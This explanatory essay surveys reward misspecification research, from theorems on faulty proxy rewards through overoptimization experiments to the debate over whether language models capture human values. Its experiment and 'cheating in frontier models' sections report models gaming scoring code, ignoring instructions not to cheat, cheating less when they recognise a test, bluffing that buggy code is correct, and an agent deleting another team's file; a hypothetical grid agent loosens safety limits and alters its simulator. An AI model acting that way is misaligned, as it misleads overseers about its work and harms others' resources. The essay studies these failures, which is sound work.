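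In their example, a restaurant's owners train an AI agent to value both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction, and give it accurate data on both. By using cheaper ingredients, the agent can serve more meals, but customers are less satisfied. For some tradeoff proxies, the best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody, even though the agent would always choose more satisfaction if the number of meals stayed the same. The informal account of this work, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, points out that a real restaurant involves far more than two features. An agent that valued only these two might fund a robbery of a wealthier restaurant, which would again be a failure of omission.

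The features could also be the interests of different people. A machine that gave some weight to everyone's interests might still choose a world in which one person gets almost nothing.

Giving a feature slightly too little weight doesn't necessarily do much damage. In the happiness example, suppose true utility is still x + y but the proxy is x + wy, where w is the weight on beauty.

| Weight on beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
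|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.05 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Halving the weight on beauty leaves utility less than 3% below its maximum. The weight has to be about 19 times too small before the result is as bad as leaving beauty out. As the machine gives up beauty, each further gain in happiness requires giving up more of it, so even a small weight is enough to stop the machine from giving up beauty entirely. This somewhat supports Grace's view that slightly wrong values may do little harm, but it depends on how curved this frontier is. On a straighter one, the same error would move the machine further from the best balance.

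Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that bad tradeoff proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that likelihood requires a probability for each proxy. The estimate can be made as high or as low as you like, even under the natural assumption that training favours simple functions, because a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. The theorem about omission is much stronger in this respect because it applies to every subset proxy.

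A tradeoff proxy is *catastrophic*, rather than partially catastrophic, if it leads to the worst of all feasible states. This can happen only if the set of feasible states has an unusual shape. In the restaurant, serving many terrible meals is still better than serving none. More generally, if it is possible to waste resources and make everything worse, the worst state isn't on the frontier.

Total catastrophe requires a feasible state that is neither better all round nor worse all round than any other. Cross and colleagues draw a tilted rhombus with two such corners and describe this kind of region as "not terribly natural". A simpler example is a charity that must divide exactly £5 million between two hospitals, giving a to hospital A and b to hospital B. If true utility is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b, maximizing the proxy sends all the money to hospital B, which is the worst possible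 division. But hospital B still gets £5 million, so an outcome can be catastrophic in this technical sense without being terrible. Sets of feasible states in which no tradeoff proxy does any harm are equally unusual, because they must contain one state that is best in every respect.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A reward can also fail because it includes something that people want only as a means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that keeps cooking vegetables is less useful than one that finds her a healthier ice cream.

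To show how much harm this confusion can do, they describe an agent that moves between three states. It starts in an ordinary state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance ε of reaching a stepping stone, where the true reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and then returns the agent to the ordinary state. People want the agent to maximize its average reward per step.

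Suppose ε is 1/100 and M is 100. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the ordinary state for each visit to the stepping stone and the goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the stepping stone +5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. By this proxy, an agent that always moves on averages about 1.03 per step, while one that stays on the stepping stone averages 5. The agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever, earning a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average possible. A proxy reward of just 1 for the stepping stone would produce the same result.

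This happens because the goal is hard to revisit and the stepping stone is easy to occupy. If the agent's chance of leaving the ordinary state were above 1/19, a proxy reward of 5 would no longer mislead it. Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy that mixes even a small, fixed amount of the reward people expect to follow from each state into the true reward leads to the worst possible average when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

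Learning rewards from human preferences can mix the true reward with the future reward people expect. People comparing two short clips of an agent's behaviour may prefer the one that ends nearer the goal, even if the agent achieves nothing in either. A common training method assumes that people judge only what happens during the clip, so it treats being near the goal as a reward in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that with single-step clips and unlimited data, the learned reward equals the future reward people expect from each state, apart from a constant. With longer clips, it is a mixture of that expectation and the true reward.

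An experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) had already produced this behaviour in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. To complete the level, the agent had to climb a ladder and get a key. The learned reward gave it credit for reaching the top of the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and left the agent with no more reward to collect.

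Yudkowsky explained human desires similarly, and Marklund and colleagues cite research that treats the desires for food and play as rewards that sped up learning. Engineers also add rewards for progress to speed up learning. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal without reaching it. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to avoid this problem when people write the reward themselves. Their method in effect subtracts as much reward when the agent moves away from the goal as it adds when the agent moves closer, so the agent gains no reward overall by going in circles. A reward learned from human choices doesn't automatically have this property.

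Marklund and colleagues proved their theorem only for the three-state example, and they think real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their exact definition of a mixture. They still expect similar failures in practice, and give the example of an imagined AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. An AI that had learned to value these short successes might keep asking for one minute forever, because a cured patient would leave and the reward would stop. The researchers accept that a well-intentioned company would notice and fix this, but warn that the AI might then get stuck on some other step towards recovery.

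## What experiments show when a proxy reward is optimised hard, 2022 to 2026

The theorem about omission describes a machine that has finished maximising its proxy. Real training stops long before that, so only experiments can show how far true reward falls before then. Because experimenters cannot compute the true reward, they use a substitute, such as a simulator's score or a larger model's evaluation, and keep it out of training. How much an experiment reveals about human values depends heavily on the substitute chosen.

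### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used four simulators: road traffic, an epidemic, a patient with diabetes and the video game Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each simulator and nine proxies in total, which differed from the true rewards in known ways. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them with the true rewards. They also varied the agents' capability, mainly by making their neural networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger.

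Some proxies included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly. Others measured the wrong concept, and one measured the right kind of thing over too small an area.

| Kind of error | Proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Traffic: acceleration penalised too little | No |
| Wrong weights | Traffic: lane changes penalised too little | Yes, abruptly |
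| Wrong weights | Epidemic: illness penalised too little | No |
| Wrong weights | Game: smooth movement counted too little | No |
| Wrong concept | Traffic: average speed instead of journey time | Yes, abruptly |
| Wrong concept | Epidemic: political cost left out | Yes, abruptly |
| Wrong concept | Game: penalty for shooting added | No |
| Wrong concept | Diabetes: health risk instead of cost | Yes, without a sudden change |
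| Wrong scope | Traffic: speed measured only near a junction | Yes, abruptly |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway, and the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other drivers a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that nobody on the motorway had to brake. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the stopped cars made no progress.

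Proxies with wrong weights did harm in one case out of four, and those with a wrong concept or scope did harm in four out of five. This fits the example of happiness and beauty, in which halving the weight on beauty did little harm but leaving it out did a lot. But nine handmade proxies are too few to establish a rule, and the result also depends on how the agents become stronger. The game proxy that undervalued smooth movement looked harmless as networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, true reward eventually fell.

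Two of the five failures also depend on whose values count as the true reward. The diabetes agent reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers priced a hospital visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the safer treatment cost more overall. They classed this as misalignment because a poorer patient might prefer the cheapest treatment. A patient with good insurance would probably call it a success. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The researchers counted this as a failure because restrictions imposed before people can see an outbreak may cause unrest.

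The traffic results are harder to dispute, and they include three of the four abrupt falls in true reward. The abruptness matters because a developer who plotted true reward against network size would have seen little sign of trouble before the drop. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have helped much either, since it was positive in most cases where agents exploited the proxy. The researchers tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they built scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

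### A large model in place of human judges

Language models have no simulator to supply a true reward, and asking people to judge enough answers is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict its choices. Gao, Schulman and Hilton then optimised a language model against each small model and tracked the gold score.

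The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in average gold score. The results fitted two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset that rise.

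The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, and returns to zero at twice that distance. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.2. The peak is then at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 candidates and gives a gain of 1.25. With 60,000 candidates the gain is still 1.16, and it would take about 200 billion for the gain to fall to zero. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

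Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted. They chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. Both formulas imply that true reward falls without limit if optimisation continues forever, but this extrapolates far beyond the measured range.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. Halving β doubles both the height of the best-of-n peak and its distance from the start. In the example, this moves the peak from 1,400 candidates to 200 billion. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. In the traffic simulations, by contrast, larger networks exploited the proxy in ways that smaller ones did not.

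A gold model can't reveal errors that it shares with a proxy trained on its labels. In one example, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the proxy chose from ten candidates, it picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. When it chose from 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes as structural vulnerabilities, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the right answer. One riddle is little evidence about the averages, but it illustrates a limit that the researchers acknowledge. Their curves measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but not whether those labels match what people want.

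### More data and better judges

Researchers have since repeated this design with larger models and different kinds of judge. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and datasets of up to 300,000 comparisons.

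If a policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point, and the proxy is trained on M comparisons, the gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(ln M, K). Once K exceeds ln M, the proxy has no more information about people's preferences to offer, and further optimisation exploits its errors. Because of the logarithm, collecting more comparisons helps only slowly. In the theorem's most favourable case, where every comparison is relevant to every prompt, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the upper limit on the gain from 5.2 standard deviations to 5.6. The formula fitted the experiments closely. The theory assumes that true rewards follow a normal distribution, so it doesn't address the heavy tails that worried Kwa and colleagues.

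A more accurate judge doesn't always help either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied creative writing, where no program can check the answer. The researchers trained a gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, using votes to decide which was better. Smaller judges learned to imitate it and then supplied the preferences for training a writing model. Some of these smaller judges gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned in writing first.

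On a fixed set of stories, reasoning judges of every size agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, writers trained with the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak gold rating. The gold rating of a writer trained with one reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the scale used for chess ratings, that gap means the gold judge would prefer the earlier writer's story about 85% of the time. A writer trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge had a lower peak but finished higher, at 542.

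The two kinds of judge also learned by different training methods, so the reasoning may not be the cause. Raychev and colleagues add that a smaller test with a different gold judge was inconclusive. Their result still gives developers reason to be cautious about choosing reward models with a fixed test set, because the set contains none of the answers that the policy will later learn to write.

### Rubrics

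A rubric of written criteria might seem harder to exploit than one overall score. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes to satisfy medical and scientific rubrics, with a cheap AI judge deciding which criteria each answer met. Every 20 training steps, the models answered questions from a separate benchmark, and both the cheap judge and a stronger one, costing about 20 times as much, graded the answers.

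On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for the same model fell 21.5 points from its peak. The table gives the stronger judge's scores, in per cent.

| Parameters | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
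|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

The largest model lost the smallest share of its best score in both subjects. Late in training, its answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. Such answers look well organised on any topic, and many of the generic criteria rewarded that.

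Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the judge would shift the whole curve up or down without bending it. Errors that change as the answers change could bend it, so the team also examined the answers, and the repeated templates support their interpretation. However, both judges used the same rubric, so the experiment can detect criteria that the weaker judge wrongly marked as met, but not problems the rubric doesn't cover. The damage may therefore have been greater than the stronger judge's scores suggest.

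### Running the program

Experiments with computer code don't need a learned gold standard, because the true reward can be measured by running the program. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) set small puzzles in which the task was to recover a hidden program of four arithmetic steps, such as doubling or squaring. A candidate program's true reward was the share of eight test inputs for which it gave the right output. They compared a checker that ran each candidate program with a learned checker that was given only the program's length and which steps it contained.

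A single random candidate program scored 0.08 on average. Running 2,048 candidates and picking the best raised this to 0.83. With the learned checker instead, true reward peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, close to the score of a random candidate. The theorems predict this return to baseline when errors are independent of value and have heavy tails, but nobody has shown that this is the reason here.

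In a larger version with about 10 billion possible programs, true reward under the learned checker levelled off instead of collapsing. At 4,096 candidates, the programs it chose earned about a third as much as those chosen by the checker that ran the code. The result was worse when Reddy M and Karmakar used reinforcement learning to train a model against a fixed learned reward. The proxy rose while the reward from running the code dropped by 90%.

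They also tested whether an AI judge's scores could be inflated without deliberate cheating. When they prompted a language model to write persuasive answers that would get a high score from the judge, it failed. But selecting the ordinary, honest attempts that the judge overrated most produced a gap of 0.53 between the judge's scores and the test results.

### Rewarding the look of an answer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions using a deliberately bad proxy reward. It counted citations, legal jargon and words, and gave no credit for correct answers. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%.

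The model had mostly stopped answering, though as far as anyone can tell it hadn't become worse at law. The share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90% to 11%. About 35 responses still had one, and 66% of those were correct. The training set-up explains much of the fall. The experiment cut off every response at 256 tokens (fragments of text) while the proxy kept rewarding longer ones, so the model used up the limit before reaching the line where the answer belonged. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet say whether it would answer with a higher limit.

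How bad the collapse looks also depends on which measure is used as the true reward. Accuracy counts a missing answer as an error, but the researchers also kept a second measure, which gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Its average falls only from about 0.10 to 0.03, because the original model was wrong nearly as often as it was right. A client who might act on bad advice could be better off with a model that says nothing useful than with one that guesses.

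### When a small change in payment flips the result

A small error in the reward can affect training much more sharply than in the happiness example, where a slightly wrong weight led to slightly too little being done for beauty. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied rewards that can check one answer but not its opposite. For example, a test can prove that a program has a bug, but not that it has none. Suppose a model earns b for declaring any program correct, and r for calling it buggy and supplying an input on which it fails. If the model finds such an input with probability p, then on a buggy program honesty earns pr on average and bluffing that the program is correct earns b, so honesty should win when pr is greater than b.

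They tried this on logic puzzles with the same structure, using a model whose p was 0.77. When the honest answer paid 1.04 times as much as the bluff, every run ended with the model bluffing on at least 80% of the puzzles where it could. When it paid 1.23 times as much, every run ended with the model honest on at least 60% of them. (The simple rule puts the threshold at 1.30. The real one was lower because the model got better at the honest answer during training.)

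The change is so sharp because the training method reinforces whichever answers beat the average of a small group. As bluffs become more common, fewer honest attempts remain in each group for training to reinforce. Raising the reward for honesty doesn't fully solve the problem. When it was more than twice the threshold, two coding models began to call about half of all correct programs buggy. With this kind of reward system, a developer could include the right considerations, misjudge the size of one reward by a fifth, and get the opposite behaviour.

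### Cheating in frontier models

For the most capable models, public evidence consists mostly of cheating rates on tests, without the curves that a gold standard makes possible. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models could tell that users didn't want this and disavowed such tactics when asked, but instructions didn't reliably stop them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces figures in which a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

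In 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could manage ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

MIRI also recounts a comic example of a proxy error amplified in a real product. An OpenAI reward model came to score answers slightly higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained on it learned to mention them, their outputs went into the training of later models, and several models kept bringing up goblins.

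Later models cheat less on most published tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when the prompt discouraged it, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own report. These rates were lower than those of any earlier Anthropic model on that test. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios designed to tempt agents into shortcuts. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

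So greater capability doesn't necessarily bring more cheating, but a low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut the rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version. peralice calls these findings very tentative, and they concern one model, but they make it risky to assume that a rate measured on a test will hold in ordinary use.

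Cawley (2026) covers the improvement in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The headline also raises the worry that a habit of cutting corners on trivial tasks will carry over to important ones. That is plausible for an agent that deletes other people's files, but much less so for one that talks about goblins.

### How much value was lost

These experiments are good evidence that optimising a fixed proxy eventually stops helping and often does harm, but much weaker evidence that value is fragile. The medical model lost about a tenth of its best score, and its answers were still about medicine. Wang and colleagues observe that reward hacking in large models "rarely looks like total task collapse", and that a model more often learns to look good under evaluation while missing what people wanted. The two steepest losses, on the legal questions and in the coding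 model trained by reinforcement learning, were each in a single narrow skill.

A defender of the fragility thesis can reply that the optimisation was weak. Picking the best of 60,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 10, and the rubric results come from a few hundred training steps on small models. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

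The scoring also limits how bad a result can look. An accuracy score can't go below zero, and a rubric gives a useless answer and a lethal one the same score if both fail every criterion. Most of these experiments therefore could not have measured the kind of loss Yudkowsky predicted, even with a far stronger optimiser.

If every mild result can be put down to weak optimisation, then no affordable experiment can count against the thesis, and mild results can't count for it either. A fairer test would be whether damage grows as optimisers become stronger, and whether it grows faster than better proxies can reduce it. Results on the first question are mixed. Larger networks did more harm in the traffic simulations, made little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiment, and lost the smallest share of their best score under the rubrics. Most of the studies didn't test the second question,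 because they held the proxy fixed while the policy improved, which is the least favourable case for the proxy. Slow growth in damage is still poor grounds for optimism, because the traffic agents and the bluffing models both changed abruptly, and a curve fitted to the earlier results would not have predicted it.

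## Whether learned models supply the missing detail, 2023 to 2026

Most of the proxies in those experiments were small, crude or deliberately faulty. By 2023 a far better proxy seemed available, because OpenAI's language model GPT-4 gave sensible answers to most ordinary questions about right and wrong. If the difficulty is that nobody can write down everything people value, a model trained on much of what people have written might already contain the missing detail.

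### What Barnett claimed and how Yudkowsky replied

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI should now think alignment is easier than they once did. He accepted that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. His argument concerned *value identification*, the problem of getting an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones and that a developer could give a machine as its goal. A machine that understands values doesn't by itself solve this problem, since it could lie about them or refuse to answer. GPT-4 does answer questions about values, and Barnett expected its successors to judge outcomes about as reliably as an average person. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

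Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get those values into a machine's preferences, and getting even one simple thing in there is difficult and unreliable. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for someone building a perpetual motion machine. The bearings would be useful, but the builder would still have a much bigger problem.

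One of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that machines should acquire knowledge more easily than good preferences. Reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs, because its predictions fail and training corrects them. But a machine with terrible values can predict an eclipse as well as one with good values. Training can also penalise bad behaviour, but only if the trainers recognise it as bad.

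### What the older texts say

The older texts support Yudkowsky's position that his argument doesn't depend on an AI misunderstanding what people want. He later added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* pointing out that its example, the Outcome Pump, isn't an AI. The Outcome Pump has no beliefs about the mother in the burning building, so it can't have misunderstood anything. A comment on *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an older LessWrong discussion, similarly describes his view as being that a machine programmed to make people happy would understand that they didn't want a permanent dopamine drip and would give them one anyway. MIRI's 2017 research agenda makes the same point about people, who keep using contraception after learning what natural selection "intended" sex for.

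However, Barnett found passages that present specifying the goal as a separate difficulty. The same agenda calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions in machine-readable form. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he discussed the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's goal left out other things Mickey cares about.

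MIRI described both difficulties, and Barnett is right that specification was one of them. But MIRI's agenda also proposed a solution: machines could learn values from examples, much as programs learn to recognise cats. GPT-4's moral judgement looks more like a success for that proposal than a refutation of MIRI. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected this much language ability so long before AI matched people at science. A critic in the discussion pointed out that developers can use this ability now, for instance by having systems reason in ordinary language that people can check.

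MIRI also had in mind a more demanding function than the one GPT-4 provides. Barnett quotes a definition from Arbital in which the function takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its value. GPT-4 takes a few paragraphs, in which somebody has already selected what matters. If the paragraphs describe the mother's rescue but leave out the neighbour who died, GPT-4 will wrongly judge the outcome to be good.

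People in the debate also meant different things by "human values". Some meant what people say when asked, which GPT-4 can supply, while others meant what people would conclude after very long reflection, which nobody can look up. Barnett treats the second meaning as an aspiration, and quotes Yudkowsky saying that by "difficult" he means that present methods can't even reliably produce an AI that won't kill everyone. That reply is fair, but it shifts the question from whether a model's judgements are accurate to what a machine would do with them.

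### Knowledge, reward and aims

A model's knowledge of values is its ability to predict how people would judge an outcome. It can have this knowledge without sharing the values, just as a historian can know what the Aztecs valued without wanting any of it. A reward is a score that developers compute from such predictions and use to train or steer a system. Developers do this routinely, because a reward model usually starts as a copy of a pretrained language model and can draw on what that model has learned. The system's aims are what it pursues when it acts. A model can predict people's judgments well and still produce a bad reward, and a system trained on a good reward can still have bad aims.

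The fragility argument is about whatever a powerful optimiser pursues. That includes a reward if some system maximises it, but not knowledge by itself.

Barnett's proposal is mainly about the reward. He says it would be unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, since Yudkowsky himself wrote in his essay of capturing "all the judgments you would make". That standard is reasonable for judging ordinary outcomes. But an average person would overrate some outcomes, and a strong optimiser would find them, just as the models in the rubric experiments found outcomes that their judge overrated.

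The evidence about aims is harder to interpret. One alignment researcher asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. The model follows instructions and mostly does what people mean, which is also how we would recognise a helpful person. Another commenter was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences, but thought the question had always been whether a powerful AI would care *robustly*, meaning that its concern would extend correctly to new situations and survive far stronger optimisation. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could, without separate filters, build models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules.

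Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that good behaviour can't establish alignment, and that any fixed account of values will go out of date because AI changes what the words in it mean. Suppose developers train a system to be "transparent" when that means explaining itself clearly. Later it becomes able to produce clear explanations that don't match its processing, and the people who rate it can't tell. This is a problem for a fixed reward. But if you described the two kinds of transparency to most people, they would know at once which they wanted, and a language model could probably predict their answer. The difficulty is in detecting the false explanations. Spizzirri also relies on Hume's point that facts about what people choose don't entail what they ought to choose, but a developer only needs those facts to support a good guess.

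### Counting the missing bits

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's values a reward must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. In their model, the true reward r\* gives every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. A designer sends the agent a message about r\*, and the agent builds a proxy r̂ from it. The agent then learns exactly how likely each policy is to produce each outcome and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

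The mutual information I(r\*; r̂) measures how much the proxy reveals about the true reward, in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the designer's message always has k bits, then k must be at least I(r\*; r̂). Proving that a safe proxy needs a great deal of mutual information therefore proves that the designer has to supply a great deal of data. (If the length can vary, the average message may be very slightly shorter, by about 21 bits in a million.)

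The researchers define a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An *uninformed policy* is a way of acting that reflects no knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and stays there. V₀ is the highest average true reward that any such policy achieves, which is roughly the value of the world before AI does anything.

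An *uninformed reward* also reflects no knowledge of either, but the agent that maximises it knows the environment perfectly. For example, a superintelligent robot that feeds its camera images into an untrained network and tries to maximise the output might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. V̄ is the best average true reward from maximising an uninformed reward, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. Marklund and colleagues consider situations where V̄ and σ̄ are near zero and V₀ is well above it. They call average performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V†, which they place somewhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

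Their main theorem has three conditions. The agent's average true reward is at least V†. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. And the true reward is independent of which probability distributions over outcomes the agent's policies can produce. Then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)), the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. An outcome's *attainability* is the probability that an agent who knew the environment and aimed for exactly that outcome would get it, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The number p is the highest attainability of any outcome.

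For example, suppose outcomes are either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. One in 1,000 outcomes is safe, and each outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable. An uninformed policy leaves the world safe 90% of the time, so V₀ is 0.9. V̄ is 0.001 and σ̄ is about 0.032. With the threshold at 0.5, D is about 1.96, and the proxy needs at least 1,960 bits of information about the true reward. If each outcome had a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy would need at least 1.96 million bits.

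In a simple case of the proof, the outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 groups, exactly one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will pick the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in that group. The designer must send the message without knowing which group that will be, so the top-ranked outcome must be safe at least half the time, averaged across the groups. A random choice would be safe one time in 1,000, and raising that to one in two takes about 4 bits per group. Because the rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with another, so 1,000 groups need about 4,000 bits. The general theorem gives a lower figure because it covers many other distributions of rewards.

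### Incompetence and the right amount of capability

The researchers illustrate the danger with an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent acted at random, engineers would reject its changes and the grid would run as before. But suppose the agent is highly capable and its proxy rewards fewer outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent can therefore reduce outages by loosening the limits, and keep passing the tests by altering the simulator. These changes make a huge blackout more likely.

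The model assumes that incompetent behaviour is safe, and the theorem doesn't prove it. In the simple case, Marklund and colleagues stipulate that a random policy is more likely to lead to safety than a random outcome is to be safe. This is plausible for a robot that can't stand up, but less so for a system that already controls something dangerous. Kwa and colleagues warn about very capable systems that act more or less at random. Their warning can be reconciled with the assumption if Marklund and colleagues mean random actions, such as keystrokes, which usually achieve nothing, and Kwa and colleagues mean random goals, which are dangerous when a capable agent pursues them.

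Limiting capability can also make a poor proxy useful. For this result, which the researchers call Goldilocks' Law, they assume a finite number of policies and outcomes. The agent starts with P₀, an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and moves to the mixture P that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where λ is the optimisation pressure. Suppose there is some chance that the starting policies differ in true value. Then for any number of bits K above zero, however small, there is a proxy with at most K bits of information about the true reward, and a value of λ, for which the agent does better than V₀.

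The proof uses a proxy equal to a tiny multiple of the true reward plus random noise. At first, slightly more pressure shifts the mixture towards policies with higher proxy scores, which are slightly better on average. Suppose the mixture starts evenly split between two policies worth 1 and 0, so its average is 0.5. If the proxy is a tenth of the true reward plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, setting λ to 0.2 raises the average to about 0.505. The theorem guarantees some improvement for a suitable proxy, but the improvement may be this small, and the theorem doesn't specify which λ to use.

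### What the bound assumes

The designer has to specify the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, so the answer key has to cover every question. If the student could see the question and then ask for help, about 4 bits would be enough instead of 4,000. Marklund and colleagues say that an agent should do better if people can keep correcting its reward, but they leave to future work the conditions under which this would avoid catastrophe. They also leave open whether a trained model behaves as if it were maximising anything.

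The theorem also requires the reward to depend only on outcomes, which is what the researchers mean by "consequentialist". It doesn't cover objectives that evaluate actions directly, such as training a system to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that modern industrial methods produce, but the bound can be very weak for some of them. If the outcome is just a chatbot's answer to one known prompt, the chatbot can produce any answer with certainty. Then p is 1, and the 1,960 bits in the example become about 2. The requirement becomes large when an agent has to act in a world whose possibilities the designer can't predict.

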